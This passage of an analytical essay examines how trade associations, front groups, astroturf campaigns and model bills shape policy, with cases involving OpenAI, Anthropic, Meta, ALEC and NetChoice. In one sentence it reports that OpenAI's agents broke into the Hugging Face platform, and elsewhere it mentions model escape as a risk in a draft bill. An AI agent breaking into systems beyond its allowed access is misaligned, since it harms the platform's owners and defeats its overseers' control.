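More importantly for the question of control, the test measures only whether an association lobbies, not which side it takes. TechNet and ITI lobby no matter who is on their boards, so a new director could change what they ask for without affecting this measure.

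In *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013), management scholar Michael Barnett compared the spending of 148 major trade associations with profits in their industries. Associations spent more when the profits of the industry's four largest firms fell, but their spending had no relation to the profitability of the industry as a whole. Barnett infers that large firms control the agenda and may use associations for their own ends.

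That reading is reasonable, since an association that served everyone should also respond when smaller firms are in trouble. But in Olson's theory, too, large firms pay most of the cost, and they don't necessarily decide how the association uses the money. They might contribute more when their profits fall, and the association might spend the money on a law that every member wants. Neither spending totals nor lobbying records can show whether large firms direct the spending or only fund it.

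### How the largest banks shrank their association

Large members can also take control by removing the others. In 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable represented banks, insurers, asset managers and payment companies. That December its board changed the bylaws to admit only banks with at least $25 billion in assets, plus Visa and Mastercard. Egerod and colleagues report that 37 companies lost their membership with about two months' notice.

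One of them was the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive, Michael Tipsord, was due to become the Roundtable's chairman in 2018, according to Dodd Frank Update. His vote and his upcoming title did not protect him. The wider membership had little say. Tim Pawlenty, the Roundtable's chief executive, said the membership "wasn't directly involved" and that some members may not have known about the plan, according to HousingWire's *Tim Pawlenty resigning as CEO of Financial Services Roundtable*.

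Brian Moynihan, who ran Bank of America and chaired the Roundtable, reportedly led the change. The heads of large regional banks supported him, so the split wasn't simply between the very biggest banks and everyone else. Besides power, the banks wanted a group that could take positions on controversial issues. William Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, said of the old Roundtable that "you couldn't pick anything that was controversial" without upsetting half the group, according to American Banker's *New bank lobbying group excludes Goldman and Morgan Stanley*. An association with fewer kinds of members can take stronger positions, even if no member gains more influence over the others.

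The Roundtable then agreed to merge with the Clearing House Association, another banking group. The chief executives of the biggest banks also pushed for this merger, according to American Banker's *Trade group merger underscores big banks' lobbying shift*. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase wanted a body that concentrated on research, while regional banks with small Washington offices wanted one that actively lobbied Congress and made political donations. Some regional banks discussed dropping out. The banks also had to decide how to divide the board seats, since all 25 Clearing House members had been on its board and the merged group didn't have room for everyone.

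The merged group, the Bank Policy Institute, opened in July 2018. A bank's size gave it influence only if the bank was already a member and had allies in the group. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were not expected to be founding members, although both are far larger than most of the banks that were. Dimon thought they didn't fit a group for retail banks, and regional bankers wanted to limit the number of large Wall Street banks.

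### The Chamber's three votes in 1962

The Chamber of Commerce's 1962 annual meeting shows more clearly how leaders can overcome opposition from their own members. The meeting backed President Kennedy's trade bill, but only on the third vote. Time reported that protectionists had complained about the Chamber's liberal trade policy at an annual meeting a few years earlier.

About 1,000 delegates debated the board's position for two hours. Some objected that they had no chance to vote on tariffs themselves, and others thought a divided Chamber should stay out of the issue. The leaders didn't need extra votes or higher dues because they controlled the wording of the motion and could keep calling votes until they won.

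The leaders could also fall back on the Chamber's 1960 resolution for freer trade, which was valid for three years. Many members disliked the bill's compensation for workers and companies hurt by imports, and if the motion had failed for good, the Chamber would have lost only its mandate to oppose that compensation. A vote against the leadership would therefore have left protectionist members worse off. Congress eventually kept some of the compensation, and the Chamber's leaders accepted it.

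Egerod and colleagues regard the Chamber's support as pivotal. That may be too strong, since the House passed the bill by 298 votes to 125, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 166*. The Chamber may have done more to prevent damaging amendments than to secure passage. The episode shows that the board could overcome opposition on the floor, but not that the biggest members had told the board what to do.

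### Do the staff run the association?

Staff may hold some of the power that outsiders attribute to large members. The journalist Alyssa Katz argues in *The Influence Machine* (2015) that Tom Donohue, the Chamber's long-time president, captured the organization and used it to promote his own right-wing views. If she is right, a company could spend years paying for lobbying that neither it nor most other members had chosen.

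Egerod and colleagues are sceptical of this account because companies that dislike what an association does can easily leave. They think staff control is more likely where membership is spread across many companies than where a few dominate. That seems right, because a small firm among thousands of Chamber members has little reason to read the president's speeches, while a company that pays hundreds of thousands of dollars to a group of eighty will probably notice what the group is doing.

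Chief executives tend to outlast boards. Over six-year intervals, 51% of associations kept the same top executive at least once, but only 17% kept half of their board. Long service gives an executive contacts and knowledge that a new director lacks. But it is weak evidence that executives have captured their associations, because members also have reason to keep an executive who does what they want.

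The bankers' case, by contrast, suggests that an association's staff probably can't do much to stop members as powerful as bank chief executives when they care enough to spend their own time on it. Pawlenty was a former governor who made $2.7 million in 2016, but he said of the decision to remove members that "we didn't know what the board was going to decide." He announced his resignation about two months after the vote. Greg Baer, who was to run the merged group, was open to admitting Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, but the bank chief executives were prepared to leave them out.

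### Who leads the technology associations

TechNet lists ten people on its executive council. They include Kent Walker of Google and David Zapolsky of Amazon, two of the world's largest companies, alongside executives from Intuit, Box, Etsy, Nasdaq and several smaller companies, including Proof and CrowdSmart, which are little known outside the industry. The chair is Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to TechNet but have no one on the council, and neither do Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

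Amazon vice president Brian Huseman chaired the committee that searched for a new ITI chief executive before Jason Oxman got the job in 2019, according to CEO Update's *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO*. Choosing the chief executive may matter more than any single letter, since the chief executive hires the staff who write the letters.

Google has also had an employee on CCIA's board, so it has had a leadership role in at least two associations that lobby on AI. No similar evidence places OpenAI or Anthropic in the leadership of ITI, CCIA or BSA, but there is less evidence about those boards. None of the four associations appears to publish what its largest members pay. Their tax filings name directors, but an outsider may have to work out which company each one represents, as Egerod and colleagues did.

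OpenAI and Anthropic may be absent from TechNet's council because both joined fairly recently and council terms last two years, or because they prefer to spend their executives' time on their own lobbying. Older companies could also be keeping the newer developers out, but that is a less ordinary explanation. Anthropic does accept some board seats. OASIS Open's *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025) announced that Jason Clinton, an Anthropic executive, had won a seat that year on the standards consortium's board, which also includes a Microsoft executive. Large companies that lobby heavily tend to end up on association boards, so an absence lasting several years would be stronger evidence of exclusion.

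Google's seat probably gives it a say in TechNet's priorities and leadership, but doesn't prove that Google asked for a particular letter, or even that Walker read it. An OpenAI lobbyist who comments on every draft in a policy committee could have more effect on a letter about AI models than a Google executive on the council. Hart (2003) argues that most political issues matter to only a few companies, or even one, and that this gives those companies a motive to control trade associations. A company can try to control the association's position on the one issue it cares about and ignore the rest of the association's work.

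ITI's position on chip exports could be a case of this. In a September 2026 letter, it urged Congress to drop three bills that would tighten controls on foreign access to American chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported the bills and left ITI, while ITI said its members had reached a "broad consensus" against them. Nvidia, another member, sells AI chips and had an obvious interest in the outcome. It could have driven the letter without a seat on ITI's board, by working harder on it than anyone else. But many other ITI members also sell technology abroad and could have agreed with Nvidia without any pressure from it.

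## Front groups: when the sponsor is hidden

A legislator who reads ITI's letter on chip exports may not know which members shaped it, but can see that it comes from the technology industry. A front group hides even that by posing as independent of its sponsor. Whether an organization is a front group depends on who pays for it, who makes its decisions, and whether its name and public statements reveal the sponsor.

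Funding alone doesn't show that a group is a front. Patriot Voices, a non-profit that former senator Rick Santorum and his wife founded in 2012, opposes the Kids Online Safety Act. It raised about $740,000 in 2024, and Issue One found that more than 75% of that came from NetChoice. Few people would guess this from the name. But the group existed long before that donation, and a donor has no need to direct a group that already agrees with it. Without evidence that NetChoice decides what Patriot Voices says, "front group" is too strong a term.

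Astroturf is staged grassroots support. In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) repeat a public relations executive's account of how it works. His staff phoned people, offered to write letters to officials for them, and handwrote some on "little kitty cat stationery" if the sender was an elderly woman.

Companies also subsidize support that is real. The Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group with funding from Amazon and Google, recruits Amazon sellers through a page called *Join the fight to protect your business*, where it warns that lawmakers threaten Amazon's delivery services. A seller who relies on Amazon's warehouses may sincerely oppose such laws. But Lyon and Maxwell show that a hidden subsidy can mislead a legislator even when the support is genuine.

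### Why a company hides its sponsorship

Lyon and Maxwell's model has a legislator, a company and an interest group. The legislator wants a rule as strict as the harm warrants but doesn't know how great the harm is. The company always wants the weakest possible rule, so it would call the harm low regardless, and the legislator learns nothing from its lobbying. A group sympathetic to the company also wants a weaker rule than the legislator does, but it cares about the harm too. Because lobbying costs the group something, it lobbies only when it has enough to gain, so the legislator can learn from its lobbying.

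Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The legislator wants the rule's strictness to equal the harm, and the group wants it to be 3 points lower. The group's loss is the squared distance between the actual rule and the one it wants, plus 12 if it lobbies.

| | Harm is 4 | Harm is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule the group wants | 1 | 5 |
| Group's loss if it stays silent and the rule is 8 | 49 | 9 |
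| Group's loss if it lobbies and the rule is 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Gain from lobbying, before the cost of 12 | 40 | 8 |

The group lobbies only when the harm is low. A legislator who understands this can correctly set the rule at 4 if the group lobbies and at 8 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the company knows that the harm is high. The group wants a weaker rule, but it would gain only 8 from lobbying at a cost of 12, so it lobbies only if the company secretly pays it at least 4. The legislator sees the group lobbying, concludes that the harm is low, and sets the rule at 4 instead of 8. If the company's loss is the square of the rule's strictness, the weaker rule saves it 48 (64 − 16). An open payment wouldn't work, because the legislator would know that the group was lobbying for the money.

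### When the legislator expects concealment

Legislators know that companies do this, and in the model they can investigate a share of the groups that lobby. In the example, the legislator would have to check nearly four in five groups to make secret payments unprofitable. If that costs too much, the legislator has to assume that the group will lobby whatever the harm, and sets the rule at 6, halfway between the two levels.

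Leaving aside the occasional investigation, the company now gains much less, only 2 on average. When the harm is high, it pays 4 to get a rule of 6 instead of 8, which leaves it 24 better off. When the harm is low, it gets a rule of 6 instead of the 4 that the group's honest lobbying would have won, which leaves it 20 worse off. The rule is always 2 points too strict or too weak, and a group can no longer persuade anyone by making a good case.

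Lyon and Maxwell conclude that legislators would benefit from a law requiring companies to disclose this spending. Early drafts of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 included such a requirement, but Congress removed it.

Disclosure wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a company can also weaken a group's message by paying it openly. In what Lyon and Maxwell call a "bear hug", a company that doesn't yet know how great the harm is pays a group to always lobby on an issue, or to never lobby on it. Either way, the legislator learns nothing from whether the group lobbies, and sets the rule at 6. The arrangement tends to last longer with a critic than with an ally, because if the harm turns out to be low, an ally and the company would both like to cancel the deal and get the weaker rule.

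The model also assumes that the legislator wants to know the truth. A legislator who only wants a public justification for helping a company does not care who paid for a group's letter.

### American Edge and the Connected Commerce Council

Facebook, now Meta, gave the American Edge Project its first $4 million, according to BizPac Review's *Facebook funds shadowy lobbying group behind op-eds, ads* (2022). The group's tax filing for the following year listed a $34 million donation from an unnamed donor, but a person who works with the group told CNBC that the donor was Facebook.

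Campaign for Accountability's *How Facebook-Funded American Edge Project Spends its Millions* (2022) reports that American Edge used small businesses and fear of China to argue against antitrust enforcement. In 2024 the group turned to AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that at least 6 million people saw its advertisements, many of which urged them to write to Congress against unspecified "anti-innovation legislation".

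Meta replied that it had been "clear about our support", and American Edge said it had other funders too. Meta did acknowledge the relationship, so it hid the size of its support more than the fact of it. But anyone who saw the advertisements would have had to look up the group to learn of any connection. The evidence that Meta controlled the group is weaker still. A group that receives $34 million from one donor probably doesn't need instructions, but that is an inference, so "Meta-funded" is a safer description of American Edge than "front group".

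The Connected Commerce Council misled people about its members more than about its sponsors. Its president told a House committee that the group was "a small business membership organization" (*Testimony of Jake Ward*, 2019). The next year, the council wrote to a House subcommittee that was investigating competition among online platforms. On behalf of "our small business members", it asked the subcommittee to consider how platforms help small firms (Connected Commerce Council, 2020).

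The council listed about 5,000 members. When reporters contacted 70 of them for Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members*, 61 said they didn't belong. A council spokesperson confirmed that Amazon and Google were its "sole" financial support, according to the campaign group Fight for the Future (2022).

Yet the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, noted that the council's own website had named Facebook, Google, Amazon and the payments company Square as supporters. A congressional aide who looked at the website could have discounted the letter because of the council's sponsors, but would not have known that the members were missing. Claiming thousands of members who don't exist is close to astroturfing. Calling the council a front group as well would require evidence that Amazon or Google chose its positions.

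### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on children's use of AI chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and technology industry groups had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group that had backed the bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two agreed on a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and Common Sense Media (2026) publicly announced OpenAI's support.

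OpenAI was much less visible in the campaign that followed. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) summarizes a San Francisco Standard investigation, which found that three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee behind the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition and that OpenAI provided all of its funding. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the fine print of an attached flyer. In March, the coalition asked groups to endorse general child-safety principles, and neither its emails nor its homepage mentioned OpenAI. Local television reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

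Two of the 14 organizations in the coalition at its launch resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and declined to join. Some groups therefore discounted the request once they knew who was behind it, much as the legislator does in Lyon and Maxwell's model. Lyon reviewed the coalition's website for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

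The member organizations were real, however, unlike many of those on the Connected Commerce Council's list. "Front group" is the better description of the coalition as it operated in March 2026, since OpenAI paid for it, OpenAI's lawyers set it up, and it didn't mention the company in its public presentation. The evidence of OpenAI's control concerns the coalition's founding and doesn't establish who approved each email. OpenAI could also point out that it had announced its support for the ballot measure two months earlier. But the groups that resigned had evidently not connected OpenAI with the coalition, and the emails did little to help them do so.

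In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) called on groups that lobby on AI to "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in its own name to support another bill on children's use of chatbots. Since it was willing to defend such rules openly, it more likely left its name off the coalition's emails to make the support look independent than to avoid blame for an unpopular position.

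### Leading the Future and the American Innovators Network

Leading the Future is a network of political committees that spends money to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. It is an open industry campaign, not a front group. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers at launch included OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The names of its affiliates in the party primaries, American Mission and Think Big, don't mention AI, but federal law requires such committees to report their donors.

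It is harder to say whether the network represents OpenAI. Brockman and his wife pledged $50 million, but OpenAI says they acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs the network nor donates to any such committee. Many OpenAI employees had other preferences. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates, Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, according to Inc. (2026). Bores and Wiener had sponsored AI safety laws.

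Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that Brockman decided not to complete his pledge after a backlash. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from staff. A personal donation can evidently cause trouble inside a company even when the company disowns it.

A more serious allegation of concealment involves a news site that has attacked critics of the industry and whose reporters appear to be AI bots. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* connects the site to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future. The firm could have worked on the site for another client, so this doesn't establish that Leading the Future paid for it.

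The Senate Commerce Committee's list of supporters of Senator Cruz's AI framework includes both the American Innovators Network and Andreessen Horowitz. If the firm funded the network, one interest would appear on the list twice. But the list doesn't identify anyone's funders, and their shared support for the framework isn't evidence that the firm controls the network.

### Groups that favour regulation

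OpenAI has raised similar questions about its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, a three-person non-profit that had worked on California's AI safety law and supported Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, responded that OpenAI seemed unable to believe the group's staff simply cared about the issue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding and asked whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Kwon's question was reasonable, but incomplete disclosure doesn't make Encode a front group unless someone else also directs it.

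Large donors support safety research too. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood may depend on Coefficient Giving as heavily as American Edge depended on Meta. But Meta stood to gain directly from weaker antitrust law, while Coefficient Giving has no comparable product to protect. Still, Stan reports that much of Coefficient Giving's future funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings, which could make it more reluctant to support criticism of those companies.

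Guardrails campaigns for AI regulation and gets some of its money from OpenAI employees. It had raised about $742,000 by the end of June 2026, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future's main committee, according to Inc. The employees' support is public, and they don't claim to speak for OpenAI. Former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First Action, a non-profit that also promotes AI regulation. Non-profits of its type generally don't have to name their donors, so it deserves the same scrutiny as American Edge, though its founders are open about what they want.

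Common Sense Media also has a youth AI safety institute that lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders. The institute acknowledges that it tests some funders' products and says it is independent. It isn't a front group, because it discloses its funders, but the money could still make it gentler with those companies. Comparing its ratings with those of testers that take no industry money would be a better check for this than the list of funders.

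## Model bills: supplying the text of legislation

A front group can help persuade a legislator to act, but someone still has to write the law. A model bill is a ready-made text that its author hopes to see introduced in many legislatures. Once introduced, it carries the legislator's name and usually nothing that identifies the author.

Many state legislators need help drafting bills. Montana's legislature meets for at most 90 days every other year, and legislators in many states have few staff or none of their own. A bill on asbestos lawsuits or AI testing needs definitions, exceptions and penalties that fit with existing law. An association that supplies a finished draft saves the legislator most of that work. The draft also specifies details that a general argument for the policy seldom covers, such as who can sue and how much they have to prove.

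Drafting a model bill is also cheap, since the text costs about the same to write whether one state uses it or fifty do. The Fulcrum's *Secretive copycat legislative campaigns are surging in statehouses* notes that the method brings very little public exposure. Model bills therefore fit both the cost-sharing and the blame-avoidance explanations.

### How an ALEC bill reaches a legislature

The best-known supplier of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which differs from a trade association in that its members include state legislators as well as companies. It also serves aims other than those of companies. In the University of Texas' *State Capture with Alexander Hertel-Fernandez*, Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, explains that ALEC owes much to conservative activists who wanted to counter rising state spending and regulation.

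Companies pay thousands of dollars to join ALEC, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the group. Their representatives sit with legislators on task forces, each of which covers a subject such as civil justice. A member brings a draft to the task force, which discusses it and votes. Companies and legislators have traditionally voted separately, so either side can block a draft. If it passes, ALEC's board decides whether to adopt it. A legislator can then take the text home, fill in the state's name and section numbers, and introduce it. ALEC also supplies research and political advice, which help legislators defend the bills they sponsor.

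ALEC's model bill on asbestos made it harder for people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to sue for compensation. Mark Behrens, a lawyer whose firm represents companies in such cases, testified for the bill in at least 13 states, where legislators heard him as an objective authority. He was also co-chair of ALEC's Civil Justice Task Force and a paid consultant to the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, according to the investigation that Boing Boing (2019) quotes. A legislator could have received the text from ALEC and expert advice from Behrens without knowing that he was connected to ALEC or that the Chamber was paying him.

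### Which legislators use them

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, argues that legislators turn to business for the text of bills when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathize with business. He tested this with leaked ALEC documents, which let him identify the states that enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and the legislators who wrote and sponsored them (his summary for LSE, 2014). He found strong support for both parts of the argument.

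Supplying the text of a bill is a different kind of influence from giving campaign money or threatening to move a factory, because the company gives a willing legislator something useful. Its effect is also harder to judge, since a conservative legislator with no staff might have passed nothing without ALEC's text, or might have found a similar text elsewhere. The timing matters too, because Republicans had just made large gains in state legislatures in the 1994 elections, and many new members would have been looking for bills to introduce.

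Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later covered a longer period in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, comparing nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with the bills that state legislators introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. They trained a computer program to find bills that shared a proposal's wording or its underlying concepts. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals and enacted 1,573 of them, about 15%.

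In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of model bills. More than 30 reporters found copied bills in every state, according to beSpacific's *You elected them to write new laws*. They counted at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied from model legislation, of which more than 2,100 became law. Industry groups had pushed more than 4,000 of the copied bills, according to Splinter's *State Politics Are Completely Broken*. Some of the rest came from other kinds of interest group, on subjects such as abortion and taxes on sugary drinks.

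The enactment rates of 15% and 21% don't show that copying helps a bill pass. That would take a comparison with original bills on similar subjects from similar sponsors.

### What a textual match can show

Programs that look for matching text can return more false matches than real ones when most bills are original. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 bills are copies, and that a program catches 90% of the copies but also wrongly flags 1% of the other bills. It will return 900 real copies and 990 false ones, so someone has to read the matches to tell them apart. Counting only bills that are almost entirely copied reduces this problem, but it misses bills whose sponsors kept the idea and rewrote the sentences. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's search for shared concepts can catch those bills, but it may also include bills from legislators who had the same idea independently.

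The program also can't identify who first wrote a text. Gordon Witkin of the Center for Public Integrity said in Sharyl Attkisson's *What organized interests (instead of lawmakers) are really writing our state laws?* (2019) that the partners used different forms of the tool and thousands of bills nearly matched bills in other states. Two states' bills could match because a lobbyist gave both sponsors the same text, or because one sponsor admired the other's bill and copied it.

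Some copying is useful because it makes laws consistent across states. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, drafts laws for every state to adopt so that, for example, a sales contract means the same thing in Ohio as in Texas. Copying is better evidence of influence when the text favours its author on a point the sponsor had no independent reason to care about, or when the sponsor plainly hadn't read it. In 2011, a Florida legislator introduced an ALEC text on corporate taxes that still contained ALEC's mission statement.

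ALEC's model texts on AI raise the same problem. One would create a state office that can relax rules for companies while they test AI products, much as Utah's does. Another is a Right to Compute Act. Montana enacted a law of that name in 2025. It allows the state to restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A developer could use this demanding test to challenge an AI safety rule. But the similarity between Montana's law and ALEC's text doesn't show which influenced the other, and states that now copy the language may be following Montana as much as ALEC.

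### OpenAI and Anthropic in the states

A developer can achieve much the same result as a model bill by persuading one state to copy another. OpenAI has encouraged states to mirror one another's laws, which would give it something close to a national standard even if Congress did nothing. This would cut the cost of compliance and let legislators with few staff use a text that another state has already debated. It would also make the first state's compromise the standard for other states, and a state that wanted stricter rules would appear to be disrupting that standard.

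Anthropic has tried to make each law stricter than the last. After California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarizes a December 2026 post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this effort and said he believed the company had been crucial to passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. A developer that sells its models nationwide will often find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so one stricter law can have effects well beyond that state.

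Amodei also said he helped write legislation. By his account, in 2024 he drafted several possible structures for SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, discussed them with its sponsor, and then wrote much of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments. He had reason to emphasize his efforts, because he was answering a complaint that Anthropic's actions didn't match its words.

The company's help doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. Utah's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the states' most demanding AI bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

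Critics can reasonably say that such laws require little of the companies that support them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that the company and many other developers already followed. But such a law can still be worth having if it stops those companies from abandoning the practices later and makes less careful companies adopt them.

### The draft that leaked

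On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like a model bill, the draft gave legislators a text to work from, though it was meant for only one legislature.

The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

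Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker but preferred its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

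| Part of the draft | Objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval to block a model | It makes a dangerous model too hard to stop | Courts should guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power |
| Threshold of 50 people or $1 billion | Too high | It comes from California law, but it is probably time to reconsider it |
| Preemption of state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | It also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Anthropic will revise the wording and make the states' role clearer |
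| Evaluators without licences or federal standards | They will compete to offer the easiest and cheapest audits | States should have an important role in setting evaluators' standards |

Under the draft, the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would still hear about the danger, because Commerce would have to prove it, but listing only the harms of blocking could tip a close case against an order. Commerce also couldn't strengthen the rules as models improved, so any change would need another act of Congress.

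Copying also lets a company support a number in one state and later cite it as precedent elsewhere, even if the number began as a compromise. Cimino's defence of the threshold is an example. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, and its draft then used the state's figures as an existing standard.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a court involved. Earlier that year, an export-control directive from the Trump administration had led it to take two models offline. Mowshowitz accepts that the government could abuse a power to block models, but thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests first. The provision could protect the company from a justified order as well as from an arbitrary official.

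Anthropic's accounts of the draft's purpose are hard to reconcile. In October its spokesperson called the text "this bill" and said it represented "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In December Amodei described it as less than a first draft. He said he hadn't read it because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that he would probably have published a real bill. He also took responsibility for his team's mistakes in making the text look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. The spokesperson may have been defending the policies rather than the exact wording, but an office receiving the text could fairly have taken it as what Anthropic wanted.

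### Whether naming the author is enough

The argument for putting a company's name on a draft bill is that legislators can then allow for the company's interests, which they can't do with an anonymous template. A draft also commits its author to details. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic's public framework of June 2026 called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. But only the draft showed how hard that power would be to use. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the company some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, which he considers far more useful than voluntary principles. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that congressional offices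 had asked for the text, and it would be odd to blame a company for answering them.

Neely counters that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet, and that the most important parts of a bill are its definitions and burden of proof. Knowing who wrote a bill doesn't help a legislator who lacks the staff to check those parts. It may make the legislator less careful if the author has a reputation for caring about safety.

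Likewise, only the few offices that received the Anthropic draft could see who had written it. Others have published their proposals from the start. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, announced its own model AI bill in April 2024 (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*). OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on June 2, 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Obernolte and Trahan released their bill as a discussion draft to get comments before introducing it, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

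A company may prefer to test its wording in private before committing itself, and legislators may speak more freely about a text that nobody else has seen. But within days of the leak, outside lawyers, who also had the FRONTIER Act for comparison, had found problems that Anthropic agreed to fix. A state legislator who receives the only draft on a subject a week before the deadline for new bills has no outside review and no other bill to compare it with, even if the draft carries the company's name.

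## Suing states through an association

If a state passes a law that an association opposed, the association can ask a court to block it. Federal courts normally hear a case only from someone the law has injured or soon will injure, and a rule about social media feeds may cost Meta money without costing its trade association anything. The association can still sue under the doctrine of associational standing, which lets an organization bring a case on its members' behalf.

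The test comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). North Carolina had barred apple crates from displaying state quality grades, which hurt growers in Washington, whose grades were well regarded. The Supreme Court let the commission that promoted their apples sue for them. In a later court brief, NetChoice (2024) quotes the three requirements, which come to this:

- The association's members could have sued on their own.
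- The case concerns interests that fit the association's purpose.
- Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

The first two come from the Constitution. Judges adopted the third for practical reasons and have some discretion over it.

California's SB 976, a 2024 law meant to stop children from becoming addicted to social media, shows how the test works. One provision stops platforms from showing minors how many likes a post has received unless a parent agrees. Google and Meta belong to NetChoice and run platforms that the law covers, so they could have sued themselves. Fighting internet regulation is part of NetChoice's purpose. The provision works much the same way on every platform, so a court can judge it without hearing from each member. NetChoice sued, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that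 the provision was probably unconstitutional.

NetChoice failed to block the law's main restriction, on personalized feeds, largely because of a case it had taken to the Supreme Court the year before.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice and CCIA brought facial challenges, seeking to strike down the laws as a whole, rather than as-applied challenges, which would have sought protection only for particular companies. The two appeals courts disagreed about the First Amendment. On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court threw out both decisions and sent the cases back because neither court had analyzed everything the laws might apply to (Congressional Research Service, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, 2024).

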